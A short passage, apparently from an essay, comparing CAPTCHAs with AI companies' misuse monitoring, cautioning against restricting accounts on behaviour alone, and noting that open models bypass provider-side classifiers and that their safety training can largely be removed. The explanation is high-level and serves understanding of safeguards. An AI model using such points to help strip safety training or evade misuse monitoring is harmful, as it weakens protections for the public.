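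Still, AI companies have an advantage over websites that used CAPTCHAs. Those websites had to decide whether a visitor was a person, so a good enough imitation of a person would defeat the test. An AI company can look for misuse in the requests and answers without knowing who is typing, and it can combine several weak signs before it restricts an account.

It should be slow to do so on behaviour alone, because someone with dyslexia or writing in a second language may send several versions of a harmless question when the first answers miss the point.

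These checks work only where a company runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the rewriting step, the classifiers and the account monitoring. Only the safety training comes with the model, and a determined user can remove much of that too.
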